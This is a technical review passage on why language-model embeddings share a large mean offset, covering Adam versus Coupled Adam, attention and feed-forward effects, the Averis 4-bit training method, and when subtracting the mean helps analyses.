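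Gao and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalizes the average cosine between all pairs of vectors in the table. They compute it from the squared length of the sum of the unit vectors, so the penalty is essentially M after scaling the vectors to length 1. It raised BLEU, a score for translation quality, from 27.30 to 28.38 for English to German and from 31.00 to 31.93 for German to English. These gains are evidence that the penalty is useful, but they are little evidence that rare words cause the offset, because the penalty reduces an offset whatever its cause.

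### Adam's separate step sizes

The softmax probabilities sum to 1, so the correct token's vector moves towards h by exactly as much as all the others together move away. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that plain gradient descent therefore cannot move the average output vector, which means the vectors of rare words can drift one way only if other vectors drift the opposite way.

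The average output vector is large because the loss does not depend on it. Adding the same vector c to every output vector w_i adds c·h to every score, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores, so no prediction changes. This counts against the view of Gao and colleagues that the narrow cone makes it harder for the output table to separate words. A shared offset does not affect that separation, although in a tied model it does change the input.

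Most language models, however, are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this running average, called the second moment, was roughly proportional to token frequency for the vectors in the table, with an average R² of 0.85. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, the same gradient therefore moves the rarer token's vector about 100 times as far.

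The effect appears even with a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose the model has just started training and gives each token a probability of 1/3, and the final embedding is always h. The average negative gradient for a token's vector is (f − 1/3)h, where f is the token's frequency. Adam multiplies this by a factor proportional to 1/√f.

| Token | Frequency | Average push | Adam's factor | Push with Adam |
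|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4/9 | +1/9 h | 1.5 | +1/6 h |
| b | 4/9 | +1/9 h | 1.5 | +1/6 h |
| c | 1/9 | −2/9 h | 3 | −2/3 h |
| Sum | | 0 | | −1/3 h |

The rare token now outweighs the other two, and the average output vector moves away from h. In a real model h varies, and the pushes in this early phase point away from its average, m. If m were zero, the pushes would largely cancel. So the Adam account, like the original one, works only if the contextual embeddings already have a nonzero mean.

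Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose a fix called Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. Every token then gets the same step size, and the updates from the softmax sum to zero again. All parameters outside the embedding table use standard Adam. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the version of Adam used for the table, and measured the table's mean-norm ratio, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors.

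| Parameters | Training tokens | Ratio, Adam | Ratio, Coupled Adam | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5B | 0.67 | 0.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

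This is good causal evidence, because changing one step of the optimizer removed nearly all the offset. Tables trained with plain gradient descent and momentum also had ratios of only 0.01 to 0.02, as the theory predicts. However, those models had a higher loss than the models trained with Coupled Adam. The effect on quality is less clear. The smaller models improved with enough data, while the larger ones did slightly worse until they had four times as much data. The final difference of 0.002 comes from a single pair of runs and could easily be noise.

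Coupled Adam also changed which tokens have long vectors. In the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between a vector's length and its token's frequency was −0.66 with Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam. A likely explanation is that the model has to score common tokens above rare ones when the context gives little information. It can do this by pushing thousands of rare vectors away from m or by pulling a few common vectors towards it. Both give the same predictions, but only pushing the rare vectors away moves the average far.

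With a step size 5.7 times larger, Coupled Adam produced an average vector 12 times as long (1.32 instead of 0.11). The mean-norm ratio rose only from 0.03 to 0.06 because all the vectors grew, but the isotropy score fell from 0.83 to 0.01. These experiments used the same scale-dependent isotropy score as Rajaee and Pilehvar.

Some offset remains even with Coupled Adam, and it reaches a ratio of 0.14 in the longest run. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect weight tying, because a tied table also receives gradients from its use at the input, and these need not sum to zero, but they did not test this. They measured only the table, so their results do not show whether the contextual embeddings changed.

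### Evidence for and against attention

Godey and colleagues looked for anisotropy in models where rare tokens should matter less. As already described, they found high average cosines in character-based and speech models. The averages also seemed to be higher in models that both read and predict characters or bytes than in models that read characters but predict words or word fragments. If rare words were the only cause, they should be lower.

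This doesn't completely rule out rare tokens as a cause. A byte vocabulary also has unused entries, since some byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text, and Whisper predicts ordinary text tokens from speech. Drift in the output table would still be an odd explanation for an offset deep inside a speech model. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because the image transformers MiT and ViT use it and have low average cosines.

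#### Adding a shared vector to an untrained block

To study the transformer block apart from training, Godey and colleagues tested one BERT layer with randomly initialized weights. They fed it 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings, added the same vector b to every embedding, and varied the length of b. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs at every length of b. As b grew, the attention at each position became more concentrated on a few tokens.

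The cosine is higher because an untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over all 512 tokens, so it adds nearly the same vector at every position.

They also found a length of b at which inputs and outputs have the same average length, close to the lengths in trained BERT. They suggest that representations stabilise there. The equal lengths probably result from BERT's layer normalization rather than attention. The normalization initially gives every output a length of about 27.7, so inputs that keep getting longer must match that length at some point.

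#### Queries and keys during training

Attention computes a query vector q_i and a key vector k_j for each position, and position i weights position j according to q_i·k_j. Godey and colleagues tracked the average query and the average key in each head through the training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published checkpoints. The two averages came to point in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. This is unlikely to be chance, since random directions in a head's 64 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.125. Over the same period, the dot products between the averages grew in magnitude and attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues conclude that the drift makes sharp attention easier.

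The growing dot product can't be the reason. Write each query as the average q̄ plus a deviation q′_i, and each key as k̄ plus k′_j:

q_i·k_j = q̄·k̄ + q′_i·k̄ + q̄·k′_j + q′_i·k′_j

Position i applies a softmax over all j, and the first two terms cancel because they are the same for every j. For example, scores of 101 and 102 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 2, namely 0.27 and 0.73. An offset in the keys therefore has no effect on attention. Through the third term, an offset in the queries makes every position favour the same tokens, as a long b does in the untrained block.

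The queries can also have an offset without one in the embeddings. The average query is W_Q m + b_Q, where W_Q is a weight matrix and b_Q is a learned constant, so BERT can produce the offset from b_Q alone. A model without such constants would need a nonzero m to produce it, so training could preserve a mean offset in the embeddings. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations and do not prove what causes anisotropy.

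#### The Pythia counterexample

*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) disputes the general claim. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to Pythia's separate input and output tables. Pythia uses ordinary self-attention, so this result is further evidence that attention alone does not force a large offset.

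Separate tables do not guarantee a small offset, though. Qwen3-8B also has them, but Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 in its middle layers. Pythia looks less isotropic in other measurements, such as the average cosine of about 0.8 between the last tokens of different prompts. To isolate the effect of tying, researchers would need to train the same model with tied and with separate tables and measure every layer.

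### How blocks strengthen the average vector

Cao and colleagues measured contextual embeddings directly while Qwen3-0.6B was training. Their ratio R, the square root of the mean share, generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. In the deepest layer at a late checkpoint, nearly every token's embedding had a positive cosine with the average vector, while cosines with the second singular direction had mixed signs.

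The average vector also stayed closely aligned with the top singular direction of the uncentred matrix, with a cosine that often approached 1. Some of this follows from its size. When the mean share is above one half, the cosine between the two directions cannot be less than R. To see why, let s be the mean share, p the uncentred top-component share and c the cosine. The average direction accounts for at least s of the total squared length, and at most pc² + (1 − p)(1 − c²), because no other singular direction can have more than 1 − p. Solving for c² gives

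c² ≥ (s + p − 1)/(2p − 1) ≥ s

The second step holds because p is at least s and s is above one half. Strong alignment is therefore expected when the offset is large, and is not a separate finding about what causes the offset.

Cao and colleagues compared R before and after each operation inside a block to find where it grows. At an early checkpoint, both attention and the feed-forward part raised R, and the feed-forward part also changed the direction of the average considerably. At a late checkpoint, the feed-forward part caused most of the increase, while attention mainly changed the direction. They measured only one small model, but the result makes attention unlikely to be the main source of the growth.

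Attention can raise the mean share by averaging tokens. If M and V are both 100 and a head averages four unrelated tokens with equal weights, M stays at 100 but V falls to 25, so the mean share rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Sharper attention averages fewer tokens, so this averaging raises the mean share less. If attention in Qwen3 sharpens during training, as it does in MultiBERT, this could explain why attention contributed less at the late checkpoint.

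A feed-forward part can create an offset even when its input has none. Many older models use an activation function that removes or shrinks negative values. The simplest one, ReLU, sets them to zero. Its outputs are therefore never negative, and for a round normal cloud of inputs centred on the origin, their mean share is 1/π, or about 0.32. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth version with a similar but weaker effect. Qwen3 multiplies the activation by a second factor that can be positive or negative, so its offset has to come mainly from training.

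Small offsets can then accumulate over the layers. Suppose each layer adds a vector with an average of length 1, always in the same direction, and an unrelated variation with a variance of 10. After L layers, the average has length L and the total variance is 10L, so

M/Q = L²/(L² + 10L) = L/(L + 10)

The calculated mean share is 0.09 after one layer, 0.55 after 12 and 0.74 after 28. Real layers also change the average vector's direction, which slows this growth, but the calculation shows that the mean share can become large without any single layer adding a large offset.

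The growing average also changes which individual values are extreme. Cao and colleagues took the largest 0.1% of values in deep layers and split each into its coordinate's average and a remainder. Early in training, the average contributed almost nothing to most of these values. By the late checkpoint, the median ratio of the squared average to the squared value was about 95%. Their quantization method addresses the extreme values that come from this average.

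### The frequency and curvature account

Bernas and colleagues start by assuming that the embeddings near a given token lie close to a smooth curved surface, that the curvature of that surface is limited, and that the embeddings cluster around an ideal centre, more tightly for frequent tokens than for rare ones.

To check the last assumption, they measured how far each input embedding moved from its average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency. In two EuroBERT models, the correlation was only about −0.2 and 0.1. A simpler explanation for the trend is that the Adam optimizer scales up the steps of rare tokens. The theory also requires variation between contexts, which this test did not measure.

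Moving a short distance t along a curved surface shifts a point by about t along the tangent (the flat surface that touches the curved one at the starting point) and by an amount of order t² at right angles to it. On a circle of radius 1, moving by an angle of 0.1 shifts the point by about 0.1 along the tangent and only 0.005 at right angles. A weight matrix's gradient is an average of products between an error signal and the layer's input, so the gradient's part at right angles should be weaker than its tangent part by a factor of about t. Training would then strengthen the tangent directions, later embeddings would depend on them more, and the cycle would repeat.

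The derivation has a gap here. Bernas and colleagues find an upper limit of order t for the tangent part of the gradient and one of order t² for the other part, then treat the ratio of the limits as the ratio of the parts. But an upper limit does not show that the tangent part is large, and it could be close to zero if the error signal is unrelated to the tangent displacement.

They tested the prediction on ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each layer and a set of chosen tokens, they approximated the tangent by the main directions found with principal component analysis on centred early activations. They then compared the gradient's squared size per dimension in these directions with that in an equal number of directions at right angles to them. It was usually far larger in the main directions, often by a factor of ten or more. The effect tended to weaken later in training.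 At the input of EuroBERT-610m's last layer, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

The ratio would probably be large even without the proposed mechanism. The gradient in these tests is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by a centred activation. Even if the error signals were random, the gradient would be largest in the directions where the activations vary most, which are the directions principal component analysis selects. A more informative control would divide the gradient's size in each direction by the activations' variance in that direction.

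In a second test, removing the main directions usually made the remaining gradient more isotropic, as measured by a variant of IsoScore. Early in training, removing them in the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m raised the score by 24%, while removing the comparison directions lowered it by 0.2%. Late in training, however, removing the main directions lowered the score in the last layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. This test has the same weakness, since removing the directions with the most variance will usually make what remains more even.

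More importantly, both the theory and the tests subtract an average first, so they concern unequal variance. M could be large whether or not they are right. Without the subtraction, the average would add a term to the gradient that does not shrink with t.

### How the causes fit together

The Adam account completes the rare-token account. The softmax pushes rare tokens in a shared direction, and Adam takes larger steps for those tokens, which stops the other tokens from balancing the push. Together, the two accounts explain the offset in the output table, but only if the final contextual embeddings already have an offset.

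Training could create such an offset in the last layer because the model must predict common tokens more often than rare ones. Token i's score is w_i·m + w_i·(h − m), and the first term is the same in every context. If the output layer has no separate constant for each token, as is common, w_i·m is the natural place to store the token's frequency. When the context gives no help, a token a million times more frequent than another needs a score about 13.8 higher, the natural logarithm of a million. If m were close to zero, storing this difference in w_i·m would require very long output vectors. None of the experiments above tests this explanation.

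In a tied model, drift in the output table also shifts the input embeddings, which need not happen when the tables are separate. Adam moves the average of the table away from m, so the starting embeddings would probably be offset in roughly the opposite direction to the final ones, and the layers in between would have to reverse the offset. Computing the cosine between the two averages in a tied model, after the final normalization, would test this.

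The growth that Cao and colleagues measured is compatible with all of this, because transformer blocks can strengthen an offset that comes from the embedding table or create a new one. The claim that anisotropy is inherent to attention conflicts with the results for MiT, ViT and Pythia, although attention may still contribute through averaging. Measuring M/Q at every layer in models trained with Adam and with Coupled Adam would show how much of the offset in the contextual embeddings depends on the embedding table.

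## Deciding whether to subtract the mean

A researcher can remove the mean offset from a set of stored embeddings by subtracting their average vector, regardless of what causes the offset. Whether this helps depends on how the researcher then uses the embeddings, because many calculations give the same result with or without the subtraction.

### What centring changes

The four vectors (4, 1), (4, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the average (3, 0). Centring turns them into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). M falls from 9 to 0, and Q falls from 11 to 2. V stays at 2, and the covariance matrix is unchanged, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The cosines change a lot:

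| Pair | Original cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) and (4, −1), both type a | 0.88 | 0 |
| (2, 1) and (2, −1), both type b | 0.60 | 0 |
| Types a and b, same second coordinate (two pairs) | 0.98 | 0 |
| Types a and b, opposite second coordinates (two pairs) | 0.76 | −1 |
| Average of the six pairs | 0.826 | −0.333 |

The lowest possible average for four vectors is −0.333. With thousands of embeddings at the same four positions, the average would be about 0.

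We can't infer the shape of the cloud from this low average. If we multiply the second coordinate of every vector by 10 before centring, the variances become 1 and 100, and IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance fills the available directions, drops from 1 to 0.02. The average cosine after centring is still −0.333. A low average cosine in centred data is therefore not evidence of isotropy in the sense of equal variance. The average can stay above zero in lopsided clouds, but it still doesn't measure shape.

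In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff found the same thing in real models. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT with a penalty on the average cosine, adapted from one Gao and colleagues used for translation. The penalty pushed the average embedding towards zero, mostly by changing a single coordinate. But in the last layer, the score from a version of IsoScore designed for small samples was still only 0.004 to 0.007.

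Centring can also change which pairs are most similar by cosine. The two type b vectors have the lowest cosine of all the pairs before centring and tie for the highest after it. Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, V_W or V_B, so a nearest-neighbour search by distance doesn't need it. Neither does a linear probe with a constant term, or principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean anyway.

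Centring also simplifies the comparison of same-token pairs. The average dot product between two occurrences of a token type is M + V_B, which becomes V_B after centring because M is then 0. If the centred vectors have equal lengths, the average self-similarity is V_B/V, with self-pairs included. This is 0.5 in the example. It avoids the ceiling problem that affects adjusted self-similarity when the average cosine is close to 1.

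### Removing the mean and top components from word vectors

Mu and Viswanath popularised centring with a method they proposed in 2017 for static word vectors. They subtracted the average over the vocabulary, used PCA to find the directions of greatest remaining variance, and removed the top few. Their rule of thumb was to remove about one direction per 100 dimensions, and for 300-dimensional vectors they removed three from word2vec and two from GloVe. Ordinary dimensionality reduction keeps the strongest directions and discards the weakest, but they found that the top two directions largely encoded word frequency.

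Mu and Viswanath compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity on seven datasets. The treatment raised the score in 13 of 14 comparisons, by an average of 1.0 point for word2vec and 2.4 points for GloVe. The exception was GloVe on the RG65 dataset, where the score fell from 76.96 to 74.36. On word analogies, the average gain was only 0.4 points. They suggest this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels part of what the words share.

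These scores reflect both centring and removing the frequency directions. Centring may have contributed little, and removing the directions probably contributed more. The average vector was about a third as long as a typical word2vec vector and 38% as long as a typical GloVe vector, so it accounted for at most 11% of the average squared length in word2vec and 14% in GloVe. When Yokoi and colleagues later centred static vectors with equal weight for each word type, as Mu and Viswanath had done, sentence-similarity scores fell by about a point.

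Anyone copying the procedure should also check the formula. With m as the average and u₁, …, u_D as the directions to remove, the published version is

new v = (v − m) − Σ (u_i·v) u_i

The sum uses the original vector v instead of the centred one, so it leaves an offset of −Σ (u_i·m) u_i. Removing the horizontal direction from the four example vectors this way gives each a first coordinate of −3 instead of 0. Replacing u_i·v with u_i·(v − m) fixes this. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), which applies the procedure to contextual models, prints the same formula.

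Centring before cosine comparisons is still common in interpretability work. Adler and colleagues centre because a few coordinates can dominate similarity while hardly affecting a model's behaviour. But centring doesn't remove the variance in those coordinates, and they report that leaving them out improves their predictions further. Shravan centred the input embeddings of six models before looking for the nearest neighbours of words such as "run". The neighbours were mostly the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, and did not include "running" or "ran". Centring probably matters more for some of these models than others, since the average cosine was 0.45 in SmolLM2 and only 0.05 in GPT-OSS-120B.

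### Storing the mean separately in 4-bit training

The clearest practical benefit comes from a method that separates the mean without discarding it. Training a model with 4-bit numbers (FP4) saves memory and time, but the usual 4-bit format has only eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of numbers therefore shares a scale factor that depends on the largest magnitude in the block.

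Suppose a block holds several coordinates of one embedding, one equal to 60 and the others between −3 and 3. The scale factor must be about 10, so the available sizes are 0, 5, 10 and so on, and every number smaller than 2.5 in size is rounded to zero. If the large coordinate averages 58 over all tokens and the others average near zero, subtracting the averages leaves 2 in place of 60. The largest number is now 3, so the scale factor is 0.5 and the available sizes are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

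Cao and colleagues found that the average vector causes most of the extreme values late in training, and their method, Averis, uses this fact. For a matrix X with one embedding per row and a weight matrix W, it computes the average row m and the matrix of deviations X′, rounds each of them to 4 bits separately, and calculates

output for each token = mW + (the token's row of X′)W

The model computes mW once and adds it to every token's result. Without rounding, the output would be exactly XW, so the method changes only the rounding error.

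Training also needs the gradient of the weights, XᵀD, where D holds one row of error signals per token. Splitting D in the same way gives four products, but two of them vanish because deviations from an average sum to zero:

XᵀD = X′ᵀD′ + n mᵀm_D

Here n is the number of tokens, and m and m_D are the average rows of X and D.

Cao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion. They compared Averis with plain FP4 and with an NVIDIA method that uses a Hadamard transform. This transform mixes each group of 16 values in a fixed way, which spreads a large value over the whole group. The table shows how much worse each method did than ordinary 16-bit training and how much longer it took than plain FP4.

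| Method | Loss increase (0.6B / 7B) | Drop in average task score (0.6B / 7B) | Added time (0.6B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FP4 | 2.70% / 1.03% | 1.26 / 1.37 | none |
| Hadamard | 2.05% / 1.10% | 0.98 / 1.48 | 6.80% / 7.62% |
| Averis | 1.19% / 0.81% | 0.89 / 0.71 | 2.01% / 2.20% |
| Averis and Hadamard | 0.94% / not reported | 0.73 / not reported | not reported |

Averis has a lower loss than the Hadamard method in both models. But the Hadamard method did slightly worse than plain FP4 on the larger model, so plain FP4 is the better baseline for that model. Averis reduces the loss only from 2.853 with plain FP4 to 2.847. The quality results also come from simulated FP4 arithmetic, although Cao and colleagues measured the added time on hardware that supports FP4.

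The benefit depends on how large the mean is. Error signals have a much smaller offset than embeddings, and centring an example matrix of them reduced the rounding error only from 13.6% to 13.5%.

### A high average cosine that hardly mattered

A large offset doesn't always distort a result based on cosines. Holmström and colleagues compared four scores meant to measure how similarly a multilingual model represents different languages. They tested 21 models on translations of the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random embeddings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

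Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) measures how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine come from other languages. Subtracting the mean over all tokens and languages changed a model's highest ILO by only 0.003 on average and never by more than 0.010.

A little geometry helps to explain this. Write two embeddings as m + a and m + b, where m is the average vector and is much longer than a and b. Then

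1 − cos(m + a, m + b) ≈ ‖a⊥ − b⊥‖²/(2M)

where a⊥ and b⊥ are the parts of a and b at right angles to m. With a large offset, cosine therefore ranks pairs by distance and ignores differences along m. Centred cosine ranks them by the angle between a and b. The two rankings nearly agree if the deviations have similar lengths and vary little in the direction of m. An average cosine of 0.99 shows that the cosines are squeezed into a narrow range, not that they are in the wrong order. Individual neighbours may still have changed in these tests, because ILO counts only the languages they come from.

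The result was different for whole sentences. When Holmström and colleagues averaged the token embeddings of each sentence first, centring changed the highest ILO by 0.043 on average and by up to 0.127. They attribute this to the shared direction influencing sentence averages more. Sentence length may also contribute, because the average of a short sentence tends to lie further from the overall average than that of a long one, which makes the deviations vary more in magnitude. Even so, the uncentred sentence scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how well the models transferred skills from English to other languages, compared with 0.90 for the token scores.

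#### Failures that centring cannot fix

Another of the four scores failed because of unequal variance. It uses PCA to keep only the directions that account for 98% of the variance, fits a normal distribution to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high count is supposed to mean that the languages share a representation.

In every model with a high count, the procedure kept just two directions, the minimum it allows. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language of an embedding. At the layers with high counts, the classifiers did no better than chance using the directions the procedure kept, but were 96–99% accurate using those it discarded. The languages still differed clearly, but in directions with little variance. The opposite error occurred in XGLM-4.5B, where reaching 98% took 1,702 directions.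 Its count was only 0.03, the same as for the English-centred OPT-6.7B, although XGLM transferred skills between languages much better.

Centring cannot fix this score because PCA already subtracts the mean. Massive activations are a likely cause of the two-direction result, since a few very long first-token vectors can account for nearly all the variance. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would test this.

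A third score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), had a correlation of only 0.14 with transfer. Holmström and colleagues also attribute this to the direction that all embeddings share, but they centred every coordinate before computing CKA, so a constant offset cannot have affected it. A more likely explanation is that CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. The fourth score, which uses Pearson correlations and so also subtracts the mean, had a correlation of 0.84.

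The two model families with the best transfer, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, also had average cosines of 0.99 and only two directions left after PCA. In this comparison, anisotropy caused problems for some measurements but did not prevent good transfer.

### Does isotropy improve performance?

Researchers disagree about whether making embeddings more isotropic is worthwhile. Much of the evidence in favour comes from tasks that rank texts by cosine or dot product, such as judging similarity and searching for documents. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews this work and concludes that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task, with clustering and classification needing less of it.

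In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) tested clustering, which sorts texts into groups without labels. They found that anisotropy had a limited effect on how well sentence embeddings formed meaningful groups, whether they compared the embeddings by direction or by distance.

To test their claim that isotropy and clusters are incompatible, Mickus and colleagues trained the embeddings together with a linear classifier for 1,000 steps. They did this with labels for the sentiment of film reviews, the logical relation between two sentences, parts of speech and broad categories of meaning. IsoScore fell as the embeddings clustered more tightly by label, with correlations between −0.808 and −0.978. They used no held-out data, so the experiments don't test whether isotropy would lower accuracy on new text. They acknowledge that isotropy might even improve it by preventing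 the embeddings from fitting one set of labels too closely.

Their mathematical argument has a gap. Maximising isotropy means maximising the cosine between the list of variances λ₁, …, λ_d and a list of ones, which is

V/√(d Σ λ_i²) = √(k/d)

where k is the effective number of dimensions. They then treat this as proportional to the sum of all squared distances between embeddings, which is proportional to V alone. This drops the denominator, which is the part that measures how evenly the variance is spread. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 raises V a hundredfold and leaves k unchanged. The conflict they describe is therefore between tight clusters and a large total variance, and it becomes a conflict with isotropy only in some cases, such as a few clusters in many dimensions.

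#### Forcing isotropy during fine-tuning

Rudman and Eickhoff tested isotropy more directly by adding their version of IsoScore to the loss when fine-tuning, which let them raise or lower isotropy. They fine-tuned three models on nine tasks, using five random seeds. Lowering isotropy gave a better average score than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 comparisons, a worse score in five, and the same score in one. Raising isotropy tended to lower performance.

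The gains from lowering isotropy averaged only about 0.35 points, and many were within the variation between seeds. The method also had two extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances to reach a good score. The results are good evidence that these models don't need more isotropy for these tasks, but weaker evidence that they benefit from less.

The penalty on the average cosine is more relevant to the mean offset. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 comparisons, including one where ALBERT's score fell from 71.34 to 65.99 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Training a model to remove the offset is therefore different from subtracting the mean from finished embeddings, because a classifier with a constant term can fully compensate for the subtraction.

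The calibration methods that Ding and colleagues tested also helped little on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Of 100 comparisons with unmodified versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, each based on three runs, only two showed a significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce. The most aggressive method, which evens out the singular values of the output table, sometimes made a model give the same answer to every question. It also lowered German-to-English translation quality from 22.8 to 16.3 BLEU. The cosine penalty hardly changed translation quality, although Gao and colleagues had gained about one BLEU point from it. One difference is that Ding and colleagues started from a trained model, whereas Gao and colleagues used the penalty throughout training.

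Rudman and Eickhoff point out that their conclusions may not extend to pretraining, because a model has few steps to reorganise its embeddings during fine-tuning. The best evidence about pretraining comes from the Coupled Adam experiment, which removed most of the offset from the embedding table and had mixed effects on the loss.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different treatments. The studies of similarity mostly changed embeddings a model had already produced, before computing cosines, while the negative results mostly come from changing a model's training. Rudman and Eickhoff argue that any gain in similarity tasks from centring embeddings has nothing to do with isotropy as they define it. A researcher can accept both sets of results and centre embeddings before comparing them, without trying to make the model itself more isotropic.

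### Choosing which mean to subtract

Subtracting the mean of the whole corpus removes only M. Subtracting a separate mean for each group also removes the variance between groups. If the groups are token types, this removes V_B and leaves only V_W. In the four-vector example, both types then consist of the same two vectors, (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Separate averages are therefore useful when the difference between groups is unwanted. In a search system that matches sentences with their translations, a constant difference between French and English embeddings interferes with the matching, and subtracting a separate average for each language removes it. Holmström and colleagues instead used one average for all ten languages, because the differences between languages were part of what they wanted to measure.

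When the mean is taken over positions, a very long first-token vector can distort it so much that centring increases the ordinary tokens' offset. In the earlier text, the average of the 99 ordinary tokens has a squared length of 60, and the first token has length 1,000 and is at right angles to them. The overall average contains 1% of the first token's vector, which is 10 units long. Subtracting this average removes nearly all of the ordinary tokens' original offset but gives them a new one of length 10 in the opposite direction to the first token. Their squared mean norm rises from 60 to 100, and their mean share from 0.60 to 0.71.

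The simplest solution is to leave out the first position both when computing the average and when comparing embeddings. If the first position matters, it should have its own average. Other positions need separate averages only if their averages differ substantially and position is irrelevant to the question.

### Estimating the mean on separate data

Subtracting a mean computed from only the few embeddings being compared can produce cosines that are artefacts of the subtraction. Two different vectors x and y have the mean (x + y)/2, so centring turns them into (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2, whose cosine is always −1. With ten vectors of equal length after centring, the average cosine of distinct pairs is always about −0.11. Adding another text to the set also changes the mean, and therefore all the other cosines.

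It is better to estimate the mean once on a separate sample, save it, and subtract it from every new embedding. For a classifier, this sample should come from the training data so that the test data doesn't affect the result.

The sample doesn't need to be large. With N independent embeddings, the squared error of the average is about V/N, which is only 0.1% of V when N is 1,000. But tokens from the same document are not independent, so the sample should include many documents.

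The type of text matters more than the number of tokens. Subtracting an average computed from novels may leave a clear offset in embeddings of computer code. To check for this, a researcher can subtract the saved average from the new embeddings and compute M/Q again. With n independent embeddings, chance alone would give a value near 1/n. A much larger value means that the saved average doesn't suit the new text.

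### When to keep the mean

A model's later layers were trained with the offset present, so a method that changes embeddings while the model is running normally needs to add the mean back. In the last layer, for example, removing the mean would remove the part of each token's score that may reflect how common the token is, which could make rare words too likely. Averis avoids this by adding mW to every output.

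The mean should also stay when the question is about averages. For example, a steering vector can be the average embedding of polite texts minus the average embedding of rude texts. Subtracting one shared mean from all the embeddings doesn't change this vector, but subtracting each group's own mean reduces it to zero.

Removing top components needs more caution than centring, because it changes the distances between embeddings as well as their cosines. Before removing a direction, a researcher should test what it encodes, as Holmström and colleagues did with their language classifiers. Removal is reasonable if the direction mainly reflects word frequency and the task is to compare meanings, but it may discard what the study is trying to measure if the direction separates verb tenses or languages.
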